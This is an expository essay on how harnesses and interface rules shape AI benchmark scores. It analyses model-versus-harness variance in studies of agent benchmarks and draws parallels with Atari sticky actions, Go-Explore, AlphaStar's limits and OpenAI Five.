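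This limits what anyone can learn about the cause of a score, but it casts less doubt on the score itself. ARC Prize runs the games and publishes replays, so nobody has to take the provider's word for the number of moves or the levels completed. The Standard harness has hidden parts too, since a model's reasoning within a single turn can stay private. The Provider Adapter adds to the difficulty because hidden material accumulates over a whole game and the provider's software controls what survives compaction.

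Agentpedia suggests switching the features on one at a time, which would show how much each contributes without anyone having to read the hidden state. This would not solve the older problem that evaluators can't see what happens on a provider's servers, where the service could change between one model's test and the next.

### General features and test-specific ones

Chollet's distinction is easy to apply at the extremes. A harness that replays human solutions is clearly made for the benchmark, and a setting that millions of people use in ChatGPT clearly isn't. Setups that combine general software with a small amount of code written for the games fall in between.

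Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, is one of these. Its makers report that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with their production software and basic tools for running commands and searching files. The kit is general, and the harness code is public. But someone also wrote a program that turns the grid into text, saves the current board in one file and adds every board to a log, which the model can search with scripts. That program contains knowledge of the benchmark's format, so Chollet's rule, read literally, would exclude it.

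But the same literal reading would exclude the official software, which also has to turn a frame into text and a reply into a legal move. The test should be whether the added code helps the agent play. Showing the board does not seem to help in that way, but a complete, searchable log probably does. However, PRO-LONG's similar log also helped on NetHack, and such a log partly serves the same purpose as the Provider Adapter, since both let the model recover what it learned many moves ago.

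The provider's version can appear on ARC Prize's Verified Leaderboard, while independent harnesses normally go on a separate Community Leaderboard, whose entries ARC Prize usually doesn't verify. There is a case for separating them, because an outside team can rewrite its harness for the public games as often as it likes. But the separation also gives a memory system with public code a lower status than one that only the provider can inspect.

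General availability offers some protection against hidden tuning. To qualify for the Verified Leaderboard, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize expects a wide customer base to push a provider towards features that work in general. A company that rewrote its compaction software to suit puzzle games would risk making it worse for customers who write code or analyse documents. But a provider could still tune its summariser to prioritise coordinates, colours and the effects of recent actions, which would help on ARC-AGI-3 and might do so without harming other customers. Such a change would pass Chollet's test of availability, and only the provider would know whether it had made the change for the benchmark.

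## The case for scoring model and harness as a pair

The same models can rank differently in a common harness than in their providers' setups, and both rankings can be correct. Some researchers conclude that a score on a long task measures the model-harness pair and is weak evidence about the model alone. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, want leaderboards to rank pairs. Zhang and colleagues still accept rankings of models, but only if the evaluator runs every model in the same disclosed harness, or runs every model in several harnesses and reports all the results.

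The strength of this case depends on how much the harness affects scores, and studies from 2026 disagree about that. Some report gaps of 30 or 40 points between harnesses, while others can't distinguish the effect of changing the harness from the variation between runs of the same one.

### Model, harness and interaction

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long-horizon tasks, the scores of models of similar ability often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They exclude short tasks, as well as comparisons in which one model is so much stronger than the rest that the choice of model would account for most of the variation regardless of the harness.

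Zhang and colleagues start from the agent loop, in which the harness determines how soon the model sees that a command failed and how long a useful fact stays in its context. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they argue that upgrading the model doesn't improve recovery from mistakes, which depends on the harness. That claim is too strong, because the best scores in ARC Prize's Standard harness rose steeply during 2026, even though that harness offers little help with recovery. Stronger models evidently handle some of the recovery themselves, for instance by writing better notes.

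The thesis is easier to test than the argument behind it, because it makes a claim about variances. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the variance over all pairs splits exactly into three terms:

Var(B) = Var_M(mean of B over harnesses) + Var_H(mean of B over models) + interaction

The model term is the variance of the models' average scores, with each model averaged over the harnesses. The harness term is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, with each harness averaged over the models. The interaction term is the remaining variance, which arises because some pairs score higher or lower than their two averages would predict.

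Suppose two models score as follows in two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Harness average | 45 | 56 | 50.5 |

The model averages are each 0.5 from the overall mean, so the model term is 0.5², or 0.25. The harness averages are each 5.5 away, so the harness term is 5.5², or 30.25. Model A is 0.5 below the overall mean and harness 1 is 5.5 below it, so from the averages alone we would expect model A in harness 1 to score 44.5. It scores 40, which is 4.5 lower. The other three scores also differ from their expected values by 4.5, so the interaction term is 4.5², or 20.25. The three terms add up to 50.75, the variance of the four scores.

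Model A loses to model B by 10 points in harness 1 and wins by 8 in harness 2. The interaction between model and harness causes this reversal. The large harness term means only that harness 2 is better on average, and if both models gained the same 11 points from it, B would lead by 1 point in either harness. Using a common harness hides the interaction without removing it, because the evaluator sees only one column of the table.

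Zhang and colleagues also use the names "harness variance" and "model variance", but for slightly different quantities. They calculate the variance of each model's scores across harnesses (100 for A and 1 for B) and average the results, which gives 50.5. Doing the same across models within each harness gives 20.5. Both averages include the full interaction of 20.25. In this example, harness variance is about 2.5 times model variance by their definition and 121 times by the other, so a published ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

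If model A's 40 came from an unlucky run, some of the interaction is noise. To account for this, *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every pair several times and includes a separate term for the variation between repeated runs.

### A grid of three models and three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested their thesis with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three harnesses they built. The minimal harness put every earlier step into the model's input, described its tools at length and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised old steps, looked up relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried failures. The full one also checked the work after each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier checkpoint. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps, and the scores are averages of two runs.

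| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report an average harness variance of 18.48 and an average model variance of 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Separating it out, using the table, gives 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction. Most of the variation therefore comes from better harnesses raising the scores of all three models.

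The order of the models also changed. Across the nine comparisons of two models under two harnesses, the leader changed in six. But three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200, and the models in question were exactly tied in the first of the two runs.

The ratio of 7.8 also depends partly on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they had nearly identical scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) on a public coding leaderboard. That suits a thesis about similar models, but it keeps the model variance small from the outset. They also designed the harnesses to differ, and the minimal one lacks protections that working products have. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Harness variance is still larger than model variance, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their ratio applies elsewhere.

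Their logs show plausible reasons for the gains. In the minimal harness, agents often found a reasonable fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned, or broke passing tests. The improved harness kept recent evidence in view and led agents to make smaller changes. In the full harness, the checks caught failed edits and test commands that tested nothing.

### Evidence of large effects

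The biggest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that runs many models on nine agent benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses written for one benchmark with a generalist harness that uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised SWE-Agent outscored the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons. HAL's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist, GPT-5 at 46% and 12%, and o4-mini at its low reasoning setting at 54% and 6%. Zhang and colleagues cite these gaps of 34 to 48 points as evidence for their thesis.

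Most of these scores come from a single run, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 17 and 24 tasks out of 50. The ranking is less certain. Sonnet 4.5 leads in both harnesses, but o4-mini beats GPT-5 by four tasks in SWE-Agent and loses by three in the generalist harness, and a rerun could change either result. o4-mini's score of 6% may also mean that it was barely compatible with the generalist harness. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is.

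Some harnesses also seem to suit one developer's models better than another's. In HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. GPT-5 Medium (August 2025) scored 42% in SeeAct and 32% in Browser-Use.

Large gaps also appear in an experiment whose author published the hypotheses in advance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The simplest harness, ReAct, alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, and the third writes a full plan before acting. Each model tried 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones three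 times in each harness.

Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points between the best and worst harness for at least one model on the easier questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 23 points. In the most quoted result, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's API, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points.

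Neither figure is quite right. Counting the failures attributes a fault in the provider's service to the harness. Excluding those runs may remove some of the harder questions from one side of the comparison, because the error arose when agents fetched web pages. ReAct also had no text editor and had a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as in how the harness organised the work.

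Starace's evidence for an interaction between model and harness is more robust, because the test was strongly positive however he treated the failed runs. He had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. With the failed runs excluded, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between harnesses was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where it was 26, 22 and 28. On the harder questions, the extra structure of the planner, actor and rater clearly helped the Claude models, but its benefit for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to distinguish from zero.

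Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked a question that matters more for leaderboards: would another harness put the models in the same order? They reanalysed nearly 30,000 HAL runs and calculated what they call inter-scaffold reliability. It resembles the agreement between two examiners who mark the same students:

ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM / n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM / n + σ²_MA + σ²_e / n)

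Here σ²_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, σ²_IM is the variance from models being better at particular tasks, σ²_MA is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, σ²_e is the remaining variance, and n is the number of tasks. A ρ near 1 means that two harnesses would rank the models similarly. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by n but does not change σ²_MA. With the invented example's values and a very large n, ρ would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 20.25), or about 0.01.

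On real benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for Online Mind2Web to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough because HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark, and the plausible values for Online Mind2Web range from almost 0 to 0.58. A harness can change scores a lot and still leave the models in mostly the same order, as on CORE-Bench Hard, where GPT-5 scored 27% in the specialised harness and 11% in the generalist one.

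Hardy and colleagues also provide the best argument for ranking pairs. The nine benchmarks ranked fixed model-harness pairs with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but ranked the models behind those pairs with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding more similar tasks, however many, would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10. A benchmark can therefore be a poor way to find the best model even when it identifies the best of the tested pairs very reliably.

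Their result is less favourable to the Binding Constraint Thesis. When they pooled the nine benchmarks, the odds were about even that harnesses contributed more variance than models. Harnesses may therefore matter as much as models, but the result doesn't support a general claim that they matter more.

### Evidence of small effects

Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most of this evidence can't separate the effect of the harness from the variation between identical runs, because each model was run only once in each harness. They ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged.

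On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Two runs of the same model overlapped about as much in the files they edited when the harness changed as when it stayed the same. Runs of different models overlapped less.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Liu and Han also tested for equivalence. They took four of the models and 445 other tasks, and calculated the range of plausible values for each difference between two harnesses. For 8 of the 12 differences, the whole range lay within 5 points of zero, which rules out a larger effect. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than 2 points, even though Claude Code is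 a full commercial product and the tiny mini-SWE-agent does nothing to manage the model's context.

The exceptions are real interactions between model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. Replies hit the limit in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, and the lead held up in a second run. On the other 445 tasks, the model's scores in the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other. Someone who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

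Vats and Golev found small differences between harnesses on Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. For a given model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, though token use differed far more. The plausible range for even the 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points. (Another table in the paper lists slightly different numbers of solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.) Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on how to approach the tasks, which makes the experiment cleaner but removes some of the ways in which harnesses normally differ.

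With 50 tasks and one run per pair, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If reruns change 13% of outcomes here too, two runs of the same pair will typically differ by about 5 points. So the results are compatible with no harness effect or with one of 10 points or more.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, publishes estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Critics suspected that METR's simple harnesses made the models look worse than they are, so METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe.

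METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data to allow for luck in the choice of tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in OpenAI's own product, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case it had run short, but the result hardly changed.

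These tests make it unlikely that METR's harnesses were holding the two models back badly. They don't show that the harnesses are equally good, since METR reports no limit on how large the difference could be. The tests may also have put Codex and Claude Code at a disadvantage, because both products are designed for a person to check in from time to time. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 offered further help even though no user was present.

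Other comparisons of developers' own harnesses with neutral ones also give mixed results. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in Inspect, a general evaluation framework, but GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own. Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports no clear average advantage for either kind of harness on private coding tasks, but notes that this doesn't prove the two are equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.8, which harness did better depended on the type of work.

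### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models in all five of its harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation and the harness for 0.4%. But the models' scores ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Luna to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and almost any harness effect would have looked small next to that spread. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

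The top three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were only 1.1 points apart on average. For those three, the model term is 0.2, the harness term 6.6 and the interaction 5.1. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in a harness called Pi and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The same experiment can therefore support either side, depending on which models the reader compares. Choosing three models because they nearly tied guarantees a small model term, but leaderboard readers often care most about models that nearly tie.

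The table gives the three terms as percentages of the total for several of these studies. All figures except those in the first two ShellBench rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, all models | 11 × 5 | 95.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Koc and colleagues, top five | 5 × 5 | 65.6 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
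| Koc and colleagues, top three | 3 × 5 | 1.7 | 55.4 | 43.0 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 54.4 | 33.6 | 12.1 |
| *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the three models above | 3 × 2 | 21.1 | 76.7 | 2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 2.9 | 87.6 | 9.5 |

The interaction column includes noise, and in a study as small as Vats and Golev's, noise could also account for much of the other columns. Even so, the table shows why the size of the harness term doesn't reliably predict whether a ranking will hold. The HAL scores have a very large harness term but hardly any interaction. Among ShellBench's top three, the interaction is more than 20 times the model term, so the order depends heavily on the harness.

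The choice of harnesses matters just as much. Both OpenAI models in ShellBench's top three did unusually badly in Claude Code. Without that harness, the harness term for the three models drops from 6.6 to 1.3, the model term rises from 0.2 to 1.3, and Astra has a clear average lead over Fable. Neither set of figures is the true one, because harness variance always describes a particular collection of harnesses, and nobody has defined the population evaluators should draw them from. Zhang and colleagues list this among their open questions.

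A poor fit between harness and benchmark can lower scores dramatically. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. This 54-point gap, larger than any on HAL, came from the code connecting the harness to the benchmark. Poor fit may also explain the lowest scores of HAL's generalist harness.

Conversely, a harness can hide differences between models by doing most of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also hid differences, because it checked the form of the answer and not whether the data were correct. When the models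 had to do the work themselves and the scoring compared their answers with the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Such differences probably explain why Zhang and colleagues and Liu and Han reached opposite conclusions on the same benchmark. Liu and Han used finished products with many users, which have usually had their worst faults removed. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, the minimal harness lacked basic safeguards by design, and every agent had to stop after 50 steps. That limit is tight, given that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. A harness that wastes steps will fail more often under a tight limit, while the same waste might only cost money under a looser one.

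The evidence is less clear on whether harnesses matter more on longer tasks, as the thesis would suggest. Some results fit. On ShellBench, where a typical run lasted one to three minutes, the average harness effect was tiny. The gap for Opus 4.7 on GAIA grew from 3 points on the easier questions to 28 on the harder ones, and OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared only on the hardest tasks. But METR, whose tests include some of the longest tasks in any of these studies, found no clear difference. Hard questions also aren't always long ones. Varying task length while keeping difficulty fixed would settle more than another comparison of benchmarks.

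Noise can exaggerate an effect as well as hide one. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on their larger task set. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant by a standard test. Anyone who had seen only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

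None of the nine pairs in Zhang and colleagues' grid changed by more than a point between the two runs, which is oddly little noise. At the rerun rates Liu and Han measured for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their larger set, two identical runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that anything went wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

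Finally, several of these papers compare ranges as though they were variances. Zhang and colleagues found that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common harness on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved to Claude Code. They conclude that harness variance is at least twice model variance. But variance depends on squared distances, so a range twice as wide can mean a variance four times as large. Ranges also tend to widen as more models or harnesses are sampled. If models and harnesses varied equally, the three harnesses tested by Vats and Golev would on average cover a range one and a half times as wide as their two models. And the 9.5-point gain comes from a single model, so it can't show how the same change would affect the other five.

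The evidence supports a weaker claim than the Binding Constraint Thesis. Mature harnesses often differ by only a few points on average, and a large gap between models usually remains when the harness changes. But particular pairs of model and harness can gain or lose 10 points or more, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. So when two models are only a few points apart, testing them in one harness can't settle which is better, and an accurate report of the result names both the model and the harness.

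### PPO and TRPO

Researchers in reinforcement learning had a similar problem comparing two training algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, limits how much each update can change a program's policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, has the same aim but uses a simpler rule, called clipping, that removes the incentive for large changes. PPO tended to earn more reward, but clipping was not the only possible reason. The standard PPO code also included small details missing from the usual TRPO code, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and lowering the learning rate during training.

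In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues separated the effects of the algorithm from those of the code details by training simulated robots with PPO and with TRPO, each with and without the extra details. This is the same two-by-two grid as in the invented example, with algorithms in place of models and code details in place of harnesses. The details accounted for most of PPO's advantage, much of which researchers had credited to the algorithm for about three years. PPO also did about as well without clipping as with it, as long as the details stayed in.

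The parallel is imperfect because those details changed what the program learned, whereas a harness doesn't change a model's weights. But the same remedy applies, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a grid of two models and two harnesses as the smallest useful test. Such a grid can be inexpensive. Theirs covered nine pairs with two runs each and cost $216, but a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000.

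A grid also requires every harness to accept every model. Engstrom and colleagues could add PPO's details to TRPO because they had the code for both. OpenAI's compaction is private, so outside evaluators can't attach it to Gemini or Claude. They can measure how much it helps OpenAI's models, but not whether it would help a rival's more.

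## Interface rules in Atari, StarCraft and Dota

A game-playing program may win because it plays well, or because the software connecting it to the game lets it do something its rivals can't. Reinforcement-learning researchers argued about this in Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2 years before language models played ARC-AGI-3, and enough time has passed to see which remedies lasted.

### Memorised moves in Atari

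The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment. Every game began in the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by replaying a stored list of moves without looking at the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the Brute, an algorithm some of them wrote to exploit the games' lack of randomness. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It needs to try a sequence only once to learn its exact score, because the same moves always produce the same result. In an earlier test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

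The Brute's scores were valid under the existing rules. But researchers used Atari to find methods that would work on many kinds of problem, and the Brute's advantage came from reproducing situations exactly, which an agent can rarely do outside an emulator.

### Adding chance to the game

From 2015, the usual remedy was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of turns, up to 30, before it started to play. These empty turns, called no-ops, changed the starting position, but everything after it remained predictable, so methods like the Brute still did well. In the road-crossing game Freeway, the no-ops had no effect.

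Another remedy, called human starts, was to begin each test from a position in a game played by a person. This varied the situations, but someone had to choose the positions, and the choice affected the scores. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it starts near the end. The game also remained predictable after the starting position.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, which add chance throughout the game. On each frame, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability ς and repeats the previous one:

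Aₜ = the agent's chosen action, with probability 1 − ς; the previous action, with probability ς.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" sets ς, the chance on each frame that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, to 0.25. A new action then starts a third of a frame late on average, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. An agent that watches the screen can easily tolerate this delay, but one that replays a memorised list of actions can't. If the list contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

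The agent can also choose a different action while an old one is repeating. This matters in Q\*bert, where one unwanted hop can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. A fixed random delay would force the agent to continue the mistaken action.

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute and two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa(λ), with and without sticky actions. DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen, and Sarsa(λ) is an older method that they combined with a hand-designed description of the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames.

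| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the best score in two of the five games without sticky actions, but came last in all five with them. The learning methods' scores fell much less, although Sarsa(λ)'s dropped by almost a fifth in Asterix and Space Invaders. Sarsa(λ) also fell behind DQN in Space Invaders, but its original lead was small enough that it may have been luck.

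### Lives and available actions

Machado and colleagues also advised ending a training episode only when the game was over. DQN's developers had ended each episode when the agent lost a life, which could teach it to avoid dying. The number of lives left is game-specific information, and other researchers had found that using it could lower an agent's score.

In the paper's own Atari runs, the agent could always choose from all 18 joystick actions. A shorter list, with only the actions that do something in the current game, would save the agent from discovering which ones matter. Anyone who writes a harness for a language model must also choose whether to list every control or only the ones that have an effect.

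### Go-Explore and saved games

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first points, so random exploration almost never finds any. In November 2018, a team at Uber announced that its algorithm, Go-Explore, had solved the game with an average score of 469,209, compared with a previous record of 11,347 (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*).

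Go-Explore first built an archive of places it had reached in the game. It picked a place, loaded a game saved there, and made random moves, adding any new place or better route to the archive. It solved the first level 45 times faster by loading saved games than by replaying the moves that led to each place. In the second stage, a neural network learned to imitate the best routes while random no-ops (actions that do nothing) varied the start of the game.

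Critics objected that competing algorithms had to learn without saved games, and often with sticky actions. They argued that Go-Explore had solved an easier problem and should not claim the record for the harder one. Some also objected to its built-in knowledge of the game. To get the highest scores, the team had written code that read the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys from the screen, and Go-Explore used this information to organise its archive.

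The team replied within days. They had followed the no-op convention and had not known the field was moving to sticky actions. They first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, then repeated the second stage of training with sticky actions.

| Test | Montezuma's Revenge, no game features | Montezuma's Revenge, with game features | Pitfall, with game features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
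| Sticky actions, same networks | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions, after retraining | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The rule change lowered the scores of the best Montezuma's Revenge networks by 85%, and retraining recovered much of the loss. All these scores were still above the previous records, so the team's main result did not depend on the lenient test.

The objection to saved games was harder to settle because it concerned training. Lehman and colleagues argued that many real problems have a simulator, and that people who need a robot to find disaster survivors should not care whether it trained with saved states. But they accepted that some agents must learn without a simulator, and suggested separate benchmarks for each case. They also acknowledged that another algorithm, Random Network Distillation, held the record when training also included randomness.

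The argument is convincing for the trained network. It had no access to saved games during the test, so its score fairly measures how well it plays. But the score is weak evidence that Go-Explore is a better learning method than one that trained without saved games.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, later tested a version that did not need saved games. It trained a network to travel back to places in the archive, and it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. That is far below the 1,731,645 of their improved version with saved games, but more than eight times the best earlier result with sticky actions, 11,618. The version without saved games still used the hand-coded game features. Another version scored 43,791 without those features but relied on saved games. No single result in the paper avoids both saved games and hand-coded features.

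### AlphaStar's camera and clicks

Atari researchers mostly compared programs with one another. In StarCraft II, DeepMind compared a program with people, so a fair interface had to account for the limits of human eyes and hands. Each player runs an economy and commands an army in real time. People see only part of the map in detail and must move a camera to look elsewhere.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018. Scientific American reported that professionals make more than 300 actions per minute, and that critics did not consider the matches a fair fight. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that a fair comparison has to consider mouse accuracy, camera control, and whether the actions take place in combat, as well as the number of actions.

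Many human clicks are redundant, so two players who click equally often can get very different amounts done. A commenter in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* describes a theory that AlphaStar learned redundant clicking from recordings of human games, and that DeepMind raised its action limit so those clicks would not use up the whole allowance. Under this theory, AlphaStar could then use the extra allowance for bursts of useful actions that no person could match. Another complaint was that AlphaStar could control fighting across three screens' worth of the map at once.

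DeepMind worked with Dario Wünsch, a professional player, to change the interface for the next version of AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the new limits. AlphaStar had to move a camera to get some details of enemy units and to target units directly. It could take about 22 actions in any five seconds, and processing added delays of 80 and 30 milliseconds. Its average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than that of human players, but its peaks were much lower. When playing as Protoss, one of the game's three races, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for humans. In the busiest 0.1% of play, it exceeded 503, while humans exceeded 739.

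Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated players on the game's official server. In DeepMind's tests early in training, agents with the camera limit beat a strong built-in opponent in 87% of games, compared with 96% for agents without it. Agents trained with twice the action limit, or with none, were weaker than those trained with the normal one, possibly because they concentrated on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

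Speed may still have mattered in the December matches, despite this last result. DeepMind trained these agents separately under each limit, in a simplified setup, and tested them against other programs. An agent trained to rely on fast bursts of actions could still use them to beat a person.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received a list of visible units and their properties instead of a picture, and it could select any group of them without moving a mouse. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that complaints about such advantages could go on indefinitely. For example, if DeepMind gave AlphaStar a virtual mouse, critics could then object that people can't take in the whole screen at once.

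The Escapist, a games magazine, raised another objection, to the format of the December matches. DeepMind had brought several agents and each played only once, so a player who spotted a weakness had no rematch in which to exploit it. The later games did not address this objection, because AlphaStar played anonymously against opponents chosen by the server. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it.

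### OpenAI Five's version of Dota 2

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, did face such attempts. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes, as wins, 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without them, the rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams that played won at least once.

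These results came from a restricted version of the game. Dota 2 players normally choose from 117 characters, called heroes, but the matches used only 17. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. The restrictions applied to both sides but affected them differently, because OpenAI Five had trained under them for ten months, while professional teams had built their strategies around the full game.

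Hand-written scripts made some of the program's decisions, such as what order to buy items in and how to use the courier that delivers them. Berner and colleagues believed that the program would eventually have played better without the scripts. But the system that beat OG combined a trained network with some human-written strategy, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

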